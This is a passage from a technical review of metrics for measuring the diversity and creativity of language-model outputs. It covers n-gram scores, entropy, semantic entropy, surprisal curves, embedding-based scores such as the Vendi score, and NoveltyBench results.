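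Distinct-n does better on the larger collection, where its correlations on replies and three-word prompts rise to about 0.5. Some of that correlation may still come from differences in wording. Tevet and Berant acknowledge that it is almost impossible to vary content without also varying form. When they asked raters about form alone, the ratings correlated 0.35, 0.56 and 0.40 with the content label. They interpret these correlations as a sign that the high- and low-diversity sets had similar form, but the correlations should be near zero if the sets were perfectly matched in form. Either the sets with more diverse content also had more varied wording, or raters find form and content hard to separate.

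The way workers wrote the low-diversity sets introduces another confound. Each set consists of paraphrases of a single response that the worker picked, and may not have picked at random. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reused the data to test a metric based on how improbable each response is under a Qwen2.5 base model. It found that the low-diversity sets tended to paraphrase specific, dramatic endings, which were more improbable than typical endings in the high-diversity sets. The two kinds of set therefore differ in which ideas they contain as well as in how many, so a metric that responds to drama could get the labels right or wrong without measuring diversity.

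Tevet and Berant selected a harder half of McDiv to keep metrics from relying on differences in wording. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, divided them into groups of 40, and took equal numbers of high- and low-diversity sets from each group. Distinct-n has a correlation of zero on this half by design, so its failure there isn't evidence against it. On 200 of these sets per task, sentence embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.75, and human raters scored about 0.1 higher on every task.

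Human diversity ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they may partly measure quality. In pilot studies, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets, so they had raters judge the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), one training method did relatively worse on diversity with human raters than with the automatic metric, and the paper suggests that poor stories lowered the human ratings. This bias isn't entirely a flaw when studying creativity, because a creative idea has to be appropriate as well as original.

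### Which scores agree with one another

Reporting several n-gram metrics adds little if they all measure the same thing. Shaib and colleagues compared nine scores on their news summaries. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the others, including the n-gram diversity score (the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4), but only weakly with self-BLEU.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* also includes self-repetition, which looks for four-word runs that recur in different outputs. To score a text, the researcher counts how many other texts contain each of its four-word runs, adds up these counts, adds one, and takes the logarithm. The collection's score is the average over all its texts. Self-repetition was only moderately correlated with the other scores, so the paper recommends reporting it together with compression ratio and self-BLEU, and always giving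 the length of the texts.

It's less clear that self-BLEU adds much in this setting. Its values ranged only from 0 to 0.047, probably because summaries of different articles seldom share long runs of words. A score that varies so little will often correlate weakly with other scores, whether or not it measures anything new.

Shaib and colleagues describe their comparison as a test of convergent validity. It is a weak test by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because the formulas that agreed all count repeated strings in the same texts. The agreement shows that researchers can replace slow scores with fast ones, but it can't show that any of these scores measures variety of ideas. The study also collected no human judgments.

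Guo and colleagues compared different kinds of diversity across models and tasks and found little agreement between them. They measured lexical diversity as the average of distinct-1 to distinct-3 on equal-sized samples, and semantic diversity as the average distance between sentence embeddings. The correlation between the two was −0.14. On stories, models trained to follow instructions had a more varied vocabulary than their base versions but a narrower range of meanings. A researcher who used only distinct-n would have concluded that this training made the stories more diverse.

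### Shuffled sentences

In that study, Guo and colleagues tracked the lexical diversity of a model called OLMo through its training. The untrained model, which produced random tokens, had the highest lexical diversity of any model they tested.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested this weakness more directly. They gave GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B a few words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park", and asked for four sensible sentences that each used all the words. They made some sets less varied by swapping in paraphrases, and made others worse by asking for nonsense or by shuffling the words within each sentence. These are average scores for GPT-4-turbo's sentences, on scales where higher means more diverse.

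| Set of four sentences | 100 − self-BLEU-3 | Distinct-4 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.5 | 93.0 | 26.8 |
| Two originals and two paraphrases of one of them | 63.3 | 89.9 | 17.5 |
| Deliberate nonsense | 81.0 | 90.3 | 42.0 |
| Original sentences with words shuffled | 96.8 | 99.9 | 27.6 |

Shuffling raised both n-gram scores nearly to their maximum. It doesn't change which words a set contains, so distinct-1 would stay the same, but it breaks up the longer word sequences that the sentences shared. Paraphrasing, which removed two of the four ideas, lowered distinct-4 by only three points. Embedding distance detected the paraphrases better and barely changed with shuffling, but it rose sharply for nonsense.

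The researchers also tested how often each metric picks the more diverse of two sets, using GPT-4o's ratings of each set from 1 to 5 as the reference. Self-BLEU-3 matched GPT-4o 73.5% of the time on sensible sentences by GPT-4-turbo, but only 27.6% of the time on the nonsense and shuffled sets, well below the 50% expected by chance. Distinct-4 matched 61.7% and 65.9% of the time, and the best embedding-based metric about 80% on both.

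Those percentages depend on labels from GPT-4o. Five trained annotators agreed with it on an average of 80.6% of 70 pairs, but all 70 were pairs of sensible sets, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The prompt also told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as real diversity, so a metric that rewards nonsense was bound to differ from its labels. The table doesn't depend on labels, because shuffling the words of a sentence clearly adds no ideas.

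N-gram scores sometimes do about as well as embedding-based ones. Zhang and colleagues also used a task in which models explain why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense. On this task, self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o 77.3% of the time, and the best embedding-based metric agreed 77.4% of the time. Perhaps different explanations need different words on this task.

### Finding templates and verbatim repetition

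A low n-gram score is easier to interpret than a high one. Paraphrase, random words and new ideas can all produce a high score, but a very low score for texts of a fixed length means they repeat the same strings. For example, the 2015 chatbot with its four stock replies had a distinct-2 of 0.0136 on film dialogue, or about one distinct two-word sequence for every 74 words.

Compression can find this kind of repetition in collections too large for slower methods. Shaib and colleagues used it on sets of instructions for training language models. After controlling for length, they found a compression ratio of 6.0 for Unnatural Instructions, which a language model wrote with almost no human help, and 2.4 for Open Assistant, a collection from volunteers. They estimated that Self-BLEU and similar scores, which compare every text with every other, would take 48 to 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions.

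Texts can repeat grammatical patterns without repeating words. Shaib and colleagues measure this by replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compressing the result. With all texts cut to the same length, human-written news summaries had a compression ratio of 5.18, GPT-4's had 5.38 and Llama 2's had 5.63, so the models reused sentence patterns more than the journalists did. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in stories, where models used a possessive and a noun followed by an adjective, as in "her voice soft", more often than people did. A reader would probably notice that construction if it appeared in every story, even if the characters and descriptions differed.

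## Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's output was, given the probabilities of everything it might have produced, whereas n-gram scores count the words it did produce. Researchers have used entropy to assess creativity in advertisements, scientific proposals and stories.

### Counting in bits

The surprisal of an outcome with probability *p* is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy, as *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* explains, is the average surprisal of all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

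*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose a model is asked for a use for a brick and gives each of four answers 25% of the time. Every answer has a surprisal of 2 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. A second model gives the same four answers, but it gives "doorstop" 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The rare answers have a surprisal of 6.64 bits each and "doorstop" has 0.04, so the weighted average is about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would be just as unpredictable, which is 4 for the first model and about 1.2 for the second. Counting the different answers in a sample of thousands would give four for both models.

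Entropy is highest when all *n* possible outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Raising the temperature moves a model's entropy towards that maximum. The model that continued "Use the brick as a" with "doorstop" (60%), "paperweight" (30%) or "planter" (10%) has an entropy of 1.30 bits at a temperature of 1. This falls to 0.86 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 1.50 bits at a temperature of 2. The maximum for three outcomes is 1.58 bits.

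### Token entropy, output entropy and perplexity

Token entropy is the entropy of a model's choice of the next token. The entropy of a whole output is the sum of the token entropies at each step, averaged over the texts the model might have written up to that point. Longer outputs have more steps and so tend to have more entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, therefore divide the total by the number of tokens and convert the result into an effective number of choices per token, which they call the branching factor.

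They acknowledge that an average can hide where the choices occur. Suppose one model picks between two tokens at each of two steps, while another picks among four tokens at the first step and then has only one way to continue. Each model has four equally likely outputs, so both have an entropy of 2 bits and a branching factor of 2.

Yang and colleagues estimated branching factors for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 50 outputs per prompt, on tasks that included stories and news. The base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times those of their post-trained versions. The gap was often widest at the start of an output, where post-training could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. Branching factors can be compared only within a model family, because a model that divides text into shorter tokens will have a different branching factor even if it writes the same things.

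Perplexity uses the same arithmetic but describes a text instead of a model's range of outputs. To compute it, a researcher averages the surprisal of the text's tokens under a scoring model and raises 2 to the power of that average. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely ones. Ten copies of one bizarre sentence would each have a high perplexity even though the set has no variety, while ten different proverbs would have low perplexities because the scoring model was probably trained on them.

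Entropy and surprisal are easy to confuse because their per-token averages are close in one case, when a model scores a long text that it sampled itself. Yang and colleagues therefore use average surprisal to estimate entropy for long outputs, where computing the full entropy at every step would take too much memory.

Papers on creativity use "entropy" for several of these quantities. *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (2025) computes entropy over the tokens of each advertisement to measure how varied the wording is, because "diversity in word choice is a key marker of creative expression". This makes it a score for within-text diversity. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trains a model that selects its own "creativity level" as it writes a research proposal. The paper tests whether higher levels go with higher token entropy, which is a sensible way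 to check that the level changes the output but can't show that the change is an improvement.

### Noise and paraphrase

The oldest objection to entropy as a measure of creativity is that random noise scores highest, so entropy alone can't distinguish invention from gibberish. If a program picks every character at random from 26 letters and a space, its entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 27, or 4.75 bits per character, the maximum for those characters. By comparison, *I've Seen How This Goes* notes that GPT-3 averaged about 0.72 bits per byte on a large collection of ordinary text, where a byte is usually one character.

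*Novelty or Surprise?* gives the usual example of a television showing white noise, or "snow". Every screenful of random dots is extremely improbable, so its surprisal is enormous, but viewers soon lose interest. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* notes that surprisal measures only how predictable something is, not how useful or relevant it is. It describes Itti and Baldi's alternative, Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Once you know that the television is showing static, more static has little Bayesian surprise because it barely changes what you believe.

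In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) built a theory of creativity on a similar idea. He argues that data are interesting while the observer is learning to compress them, because they contain a regularity the observer didn't know about. On this view, static is boring because it has no regularities to learn, and so is a tune you know by heart, because you have already learned its regularities.

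Language models show the same problem in practice. Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell as the model wrote more. This happened with both base and post-trained models, but the random tokens are very unlikely to have made any of them more inventive.

One remedy is a separate test for gibberish, such as the one in *CLIN*, which compares a sentence with slightly corrupted copies of itself. Corrupting a well-formed sentence should make it noticeably harder for a language model to predict, but corrupting an already incoherent one makes less difference. *CLIN* left this test out of its main analyses of Persian texts because all of those texts were well formed.

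Entropy computed on strings also counts paraphrases as different outputs. Suppose a model produces each of the five phrasings of one idea from the previous section, such as "Weigh down a letter" and "Hold down a page", 20% of the time. The entropy of the strings is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits, but the entropy of the ideas is zero, because the model always suggests putting the brick on some paper. The five different ideas, from propping up a shelf to smashing a car window, would also have a string entropy of 2.32 bits if the model produced them equally often. Yang and colleagues say that their branching factor has the same limitation.

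### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) deal with paraphrase by computing entropy over meanings. They sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, and use a language model to group them. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other, so both go in one group. The researchers then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the groups. If the model's probabilities aren't available, they use each group's share of the answers instead.

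Suppose a model suggests ten uses for a brick, each worded differently. Four are about stopping a door, three about holding down paper, two about growing plants and one about making pigment. The groups have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 1.85 bits. Because all ten strings differ, their entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits. This is also the highest semantic entropy that ten answers can have, however many ideas the model could produce. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the semantic entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here would be 0.56.

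The score depends on what counts as the same meaning. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, their method separated answers that named a year from answers that named a day in that year, which made the model look uncertain. The same could easily happen with ideas. "Prop open a heavy oak door on a windy day" entails "prop open a door", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the method would put them in different groups. A psychologist scoring the Alternative Uses Task would treat them as one use and give the longer version points for elaboration.

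Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the model might give a different one if asked again. In tests on factual questions with six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, wrong answers tended to have higher semantic entropy. A randomly chosen correct answer scored lower than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over strings and 50% for guessing.

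### Semantic entropy as a creativity score

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* uses the same score to measure divergent creativity. The researchers argue that when a question has many good answers, spreading probability over different meanings is exploration rather than error. They tested 14 models from about 2023 to 2025, including Vicuna, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3, on practical problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects. They also tested four of the models on research ideas and stories. Each model built its solution step by step. At each step, the model proposed ten continuations, and the researchers computed their semantic entropy and added the most probable one to the solution. The model's score was the average entropy over all steps.

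On the practical problems, the scores ranged only from 1.96 to 2.19. If these use natural logarithms, as in Farquhar and colleagues' original entropy formula, the maximum for ten samples is 2.30, and even the lowest score is equivalent to about seven equally likely groups out of ten. The paper concludes that divergent creativity doesn't increase with model size or recency, but scores this close to the maximum might not show an increase even if there was one. Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, tied for the highest score, although the judging system rated almost none of its solutions effective. GPT-4o scored 2.08, and 21% of its solutions were rated effective.

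The researchers saw an extreme form of this ceiling in the research task. When they gave models only a prevailing assumption to challenge, nearly every sample formed its own group. The scores became useful only after they also gave the models the new approach and asked just for the reasoning that led to it.

They also compared semantic entropy with older diversity scores and found that the correlations varied widely. On the practical problems, semantic entropy's correlation with distinct-1 was 0.38 for Qwen3 without extended reasoning, 0.05 for Qwen3 with it, and −0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that this variation is expected, because the older scores mostly measure wording, and that semantic entropy is an "orthogonal measure of divergent creativity".

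You would expect a low correlation with distinct-n from both a good measure of ideas and a bad one. Random numbers, for example, would not correlate with any of the older scores. Measurement error also pulls correlations towards zero. If two scores have a true correlation of 0.9, but only half the variation in one and 80% of the variation in the other is reliable, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.57. Semantic entropy probably contains a good deal of error here, because the model that sorted the answers agreed with human annotators on only 78% of 55 test pairs.

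The paper also treats agreement with older scores as support for semantic entropy, reporting that sets with higher semantic entropy tend to have less similar embeddings. But if agreement shows that the score is valid and disagreement shows that it is distinct, no correlation could count against it. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, low correlations can help establish discriminant validity, but the score also needs convergent validity.

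The paper has some evidence that semantic entropy agrees with human judgment. Three annotators compared solutions that GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen3 wrote for 50 practical problems, and chose the model with the broader and more varied ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority choices at a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for the average similarity of embeddings, and between 0.34 and 0.37 for self-BLEU and distinct-n. However, the annotators read five complete solutions from each model, while the 0.56 comes from continuations sampled along a single solution. When the researchers computed semantic entropy along five solutions, its kappa was 0.48, about the same as for embeddings.

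The results for novelty are more encouraging. The researchers had a language model rank the finished solutions by novelty, after checking that its rankings of 30 solutions agreed well with those of five people (a correlation of 0.80). Semantic entropy correlated with novelty for all four models, on both practical problems and stories, with values from 0.23 to 0.48. Entropy over strings was much less consistent. For example, its correlation with novelty on GPT-4o's practical solutions was −0.12, compared with 0.42 for semantic entropy. Grouping by meaning therefore seems to make entropy a better measure of novelty, although semantic entropy accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the novelty rankings.

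The paper also argues that if semantic entropy mostly reflected mistakes, it would have a strong negative correlation with task success. The correlations were weak, between −0.27 and 0.21. On the practical problems, however, 11 of the 12 correlations were negative and the other was zero, so some of the semantic entropy there may still reflect mistakes rather than exploration.

### Progressive conditional surprise

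Semantic entropy relies on a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. *I've Seen How This Goes* avoids that decision by measuring how much easier each response is to predict after the others. A base model processes the responses one after another, and the researchers record the surprisal of each. If *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the *k*th response, *p* is the prompt and *θ* is the base model's probability, then

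*a*<sub>*k*</sub> = −log<sub>2</sub> *θ*(*r*<sub>*k*</sub> | *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *p*) / number of bytes in *r*<sub>*k*</sub>

They repeat this with the responses in many random orders and average the results. The values *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on form the progressive conditional surprise curve. If the responses are paraphrases of one idea, the curve drops steeply, because the base model can nearly predict the next response after seeing a few. If the responses have little in common, the curve stays higher. The diversity score uses the last point, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>, so researchers can only compare sets with the same number of responses.

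Noise would also keep the curve high, so the researchers multiply *a*<sub>*n*</sub> by a coherence term. They compute the surprisal per byte of each response on its own, take the average *h*, and set

*C* = 2<sup>−*h*</sup>, score = *C* × *a*<sub>*n*</sub>

To test whether the last point reflects the number of different kinds of response, the researchers assembled sets of 20 short pieces about rain in up to ten formats, such as haiku, recipes and computer code. The last point, measured here in total bits per response, rose steadily from 9.3 with one format to 77.8 with ten.

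They also built five kinds of ten-response sets to test the complete score. The table shows the averages with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, and the score under the older, smaller GPT-2 for comparison.

| Set of ten responses | First point | Last point | Coherence | Score | Score under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Several kinds of text, words scrambled | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
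| Several kinds of coherent text | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Coherent and incoherent text mixed | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The coherence term keeps pure noise from scoring high, and varied coherent responses score about twice as high as paraphrases. But under Qwen2.5-3B, scrambled text outranks coherent text. The paper attributes this partly to each set of ten containing several responses of each kind, which let Qwen predict the later coherent ones well. Under GPT-2, coherent text ranks above scrambled text, as intended, but a mixture of sense and nonsense scores highest with both base models.

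The formula makes some of this likely. If every response has a surprisal of *h* bits per byte and the other responses don't help predict it, the last point is *h* and the score is *h* × 2<sup>−*h*</sup>. This score is highest when *h* is about 1.44, nearly twice the surprisal of the coherent text in the table. Scrambling the words of unrelated responses would therefore barely change the score, which would be 0.45 at the coherent text's 0.78 bits per byte and 0.46 at the scrambled text's 2.36.

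The researchers then tested the score on McDiv, the benchmark that pairs sets of different responses with sets of paraphrases. The table gives the accuracy of the best single cut-off for telling the two kinds of set apart. Guessing would be right about half the time, for an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Sets | Metric | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of McDiv | Coherence × last point | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.846 |
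| All of McDiv | Distinct-n | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
| All of McDiv | Sentence embeddings | 0.867 | 0.830 | 0.897 |
| Harder half | Coherence × last point | 0.634 | 0.649 | 0.785 |
| Harder half | Sentence embeddings | 0.803 | 0.758 | 0.850 |

The best result, 0.846 on three-word prompts, is fairly close to the 0.897 for sentence embeddings. On story endings and replies, the new score did slightly worse than distinct-n on the full benchmark but better on the harder half, which Tevet and Berant chose so that distinct-n would fail. The researchers settled on this formula after seeing the benchmark results, so even these accuracies may be a little high. They also say the coherence term helps partly because the paraphrase sets contain dramatic endings, which are less predictable and so get lower coherence. A larger base model, Qwen3-30B, didn't improve the results.

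The score gave a clearer result on OLMo-2-7B, an open model from November 2024 whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The researchers sampled ten responses per prompt from each copy at temperature 1 and cut each prompt's responses to the same length. On 150 everyday requests, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after training on example answers, 0.286 after training on human preferences and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. The score also fell at each stage on a second set of 39 prompts. This experiment is better evidence than McDiv because the researchers fixed the formula before they ran it.

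Yang and colleagues measured the same model's branching factor on a story-writing task and also found that training on example answers had the largest effect. It reduced the branching factor by 42.3%, compared with 20.5% for preference training. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for training on example answers.

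Some of the drop in the first stage may occur because base models often continue a request instead of answering it. Another base model may assign such a continuation a fairly high probability, in which case the coherence term will barely lower its score. Training on example answers removes many of these irrelevant continuations, and the score can't distinguish this change from a loss of variety among answers to the question.

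## Embedding dispersion and counts of distinct ideas

The distance between two answers' embeddings measures how different the answers are, so researchers can compare answers without first sorting them into groups, as semantic entropy requires. They then combine the distances into one score, and the method they choose affects which sets of answers look diverse.

### Average distance and the Vendi score

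Cosine distance treats two embeddings, *x* and *y*, as arrows from the same point and compares their directions:

distance = 1 − (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

Here *x* · *y* is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |*x*| and |*y*| are the lengths of the arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Mean pairwise distance is the average of this distance over every pair of responses in a set. The Divergent Association Task uses the same distance to score a person's nouns.

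Suppose a model gives the responses A, A and B, where A and B are unrelated. The two As have a distance of 0 from each other, and each has a distance of 1 from B, so the mean pairwise distance is 2/3.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted an alternative from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. They make a table of the similarity (1 minus the distance) between every two responses, including each response and itself, and divide every entry by the number of responses. Then they compute the table's eigenvalues, *λ*, which describe how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they have an entropy, which the score converts into an effective number:

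Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>)

If responses within each group are identical and responses in different groups have zero similarity, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the responses. For the responses A, A and B, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the zero does not affect the entropy. The entropy is 0.637 using natural logarithms, and the Vendi score is 1.89.

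Adding a second B leaves the mean distance at 0.67, because four of the six pairs in A, A, B, B consist of an A and a B. The eigenvalues become 1/2 and 1/2, and the Vendi score rises to 2 because the two ideas are now equally common. A more even split also raises the mean distance, but additional copies lower it, and here the two effects cancel. For A and B alone, the mean distance is 1. As equal numbers of copies of each are added, it falls toward 0.5, while the Vendi score stays at 2.

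The two scores also increase differently as ideas are added. In a large set split evenly among unrelated ideas, the mean distance is about 0.50 for two ideas, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. The Vendi scores for the same sets are 2, 4 and 8.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family in which a parameter, the order, sets how much weight rare responses get. For the responses A, A and B, the score is 2 at order 0, 1.89 at order 1 (the original score) and 1.5 at infinite order, which uses only the largest eigenvalue. Researchers therefore need to report the order. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala used order 0.5 on sentences about a couple walking a dog in a park. Four sentences that described different situations scored 2.69, and four that mostly rearranged one sentence scored 1.92. Self-BLEU ranked the rearranged set as more diverse.

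A set of answers with a Vendi score of 3 can contain more than three ideas, because real answers to one prompt are usually related. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers that gave different ideas. If every pair had that similarity, a set of ten answers with ten different ideas would have a Vendi score of about 3.2.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based scores in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They assembled collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered the topics, or how different the topics were. Then they checked whether each score ranked the collections correctly. The average rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network. They advise against using mean pairwise distance,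 which did worse than both.

Part of the reason is probably that mean distance levels off. Going from 10 to 50 unrelated topics raises the expected distance only from 0.90 to 0.98, a change that noise can easily hide. A set of ten model responses usually contains far fewer ideas, so the advice may matter less there. But the Vendi score has also done well on smaller sets. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, it matched the majority human judgment about the diversity of sets of research proposals 87% of the time, more often than the other scores tested.

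### What an embedding model treats as similar

An embedding model, or encoder, learns what counts as similar from its training. In their main experiment, Su and colleagues used MiniLM, an encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Search encoders are trained to place a question close to a passage that answers it. Style encoders are trained to place texts close together if they are written in a similar way, whatever they are about.

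Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with other encoders. As expected, scores from a style encoder could not detect differences in topic. The results also varied among encoders designed to capture meaning. With MiniLM, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and their evenness. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it was reasonable at both. With E5, a search encoder of similar size, it was good at detecting evenness but poor at detecting the number of topics. A mean distance of 0.4 from one encoder therefore can't be compared with 0.4 from another.

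The embedding also represents the whole text, including what the responses have in common. Responses to the same prompt share a topic, and often an introduction and a format. Longer responses have more room for this shared material, which may partly explain why Wenger and Kenett's models looked less alike when only one-word uses were compared.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because people can often agree on whether two solutions use the same method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of correct solutions written by models. In one example, two solutions used the same property of a quadratic equation but different algebra, while a third used another method with similar notation. Embedding distance and n-gram distance were both larger between the two solutions that shared a method than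 between the two with similar notation.

The researchers traced such mistakes to paraphrase and to shared material, such as the restated problem and the setup. The correct solutions to a typical problem had 61% of their words in common, and the scores distinguished methods less well when the overlap was high. Small changes in wording or notation, such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same method further apart than solutions with different methods.

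The scores could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one method from a set with two, but they were much less reliable at distinguishing two methods from three, or three from four. Embeddings may therefore detect a model that has collapsed onto one idea but miss smaller differences between models that produce several.

*One Model, Many Modes* compares diversity measures on more open-ended tasks, using 5,809 sets of ten responses from Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Embedding distance had a correlation of 0.65 with an n-gram score and 0.55 with diversity ratings from Gemini 3 Flash. Embedding distance may therefore partly measure wording, but the ratings are also doubtful. When five models rated a smaller collection, they agreed less about diversity than about quality or novelty, and Gemini's average diversity ratings were 0.62 to 1.16 points above the others' on a five-point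 scale.

### Shared settings, borrowed plots and irrelevant answers

Stories share material too. Suppose a model writes two stories about a lighthouse keeper. In one, he learns that the ship he guides home every night sank years ago. In the other, he puts out the lamp to drown an enemy. Both are full of fog, rocks and spiral stairs, so an encoder may place them close together even though their plots have little in common.

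Conversely, two versions of the same plot can get a high diversity score when their settings differ. *West Side Story* moves the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from Verona to New York and turns the feuding families into street gangs. An encoder might place it closer to other stories about New York gangs than to Shakespeare. Mean distance and the Vendi score would then both be higher for these two versions of one plot than for the two different lighthouse plots.

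Researchers shouldn't ignore setting altogether, because moving a plot to a new setting can itself be creative. Most people would agree that *West Side Story* adds something to *Romeo and Juliet*. Researchers have to decide for themselves whether a new setting makes a new idea, because this can't be settled by using a general-purpose encoder.

Irrelevant answers can raise both mean distance and the Vendi score. Suppose a model asked for uses for a brick replies "doorstop", "doorstop" and a recipe for onion soup. If the recipe has zero similarity to "doorstop", the set has a mean distance of 0.67 and a Vendi score of 1.89. A useful second idea that was just as far from "doorstop" would give the same scores. In a set of ten identical "doorstop" answers, replacing one with the recipe raises the mean distance from 0 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 1 to 1.38.

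Researchers can deal with this by checking relevance separately. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B do the Alternative Uses Task as various invented people. Their best set of roles raised response diversity by 78.8% over the plain prompt, and 98.5% of the answers were still valid. An automated judge's overall creativity score rose by only 13.9%, although percentage changes on different scales are hard to compare. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) instead builds the quality of each item into the diversity score.

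### Counting functionally different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts different answers instead of averaging distances. Two answers are different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names is not a different answer. But if a user asks for a winner of the Fields Medal, "Terence Tao" and "Maryam Mirzakhani" should count as two answers even when the surrounding sentences are the same.

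The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers wrote, such as "Tell me a riddle", and 1,000 that people had sent to ChatGPT. Each model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. To group the answers, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs as equivalent or different and trained DeBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier on 1,000 of them. The program compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group whose chosen member the classifier labels as equivalent, or starts a new group if there is no match. The distinct count is the number of groups.

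A second score, utility, also considers quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability *p*, called patience, which the researchers set to 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and any other answer is worth its quality, *u*, from 1 to 10, as estimated by a model trained to predict human preferences. For *k* answers,

utility = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>) × Σ *p*<sup>*i*−1</sup> × *u*<sub>*i*</sub>

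where the sum includes only the answers that start a new group.

The choice of patience can determine which model scores higher. If a model repeats one excellent poem ten times and the poem's quality is 10, the model's utility is 2.24. A model that writes ten different dull poems, each with a quality of 3, has a utility of 3. If patience were 0.5, the first model would score higher, with a utility of 5.0, because fewer users would stay to see the poem repeated.

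The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives results for seven of them.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones from the same developer, but not always. GPT-4o had a higher count than GPT-4o mini (2.65), and Llama 3.1 405B had a higher count than Llama 3.3 70B (2.49). The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but its utility was fairly low, so probably many of those answers were bad.

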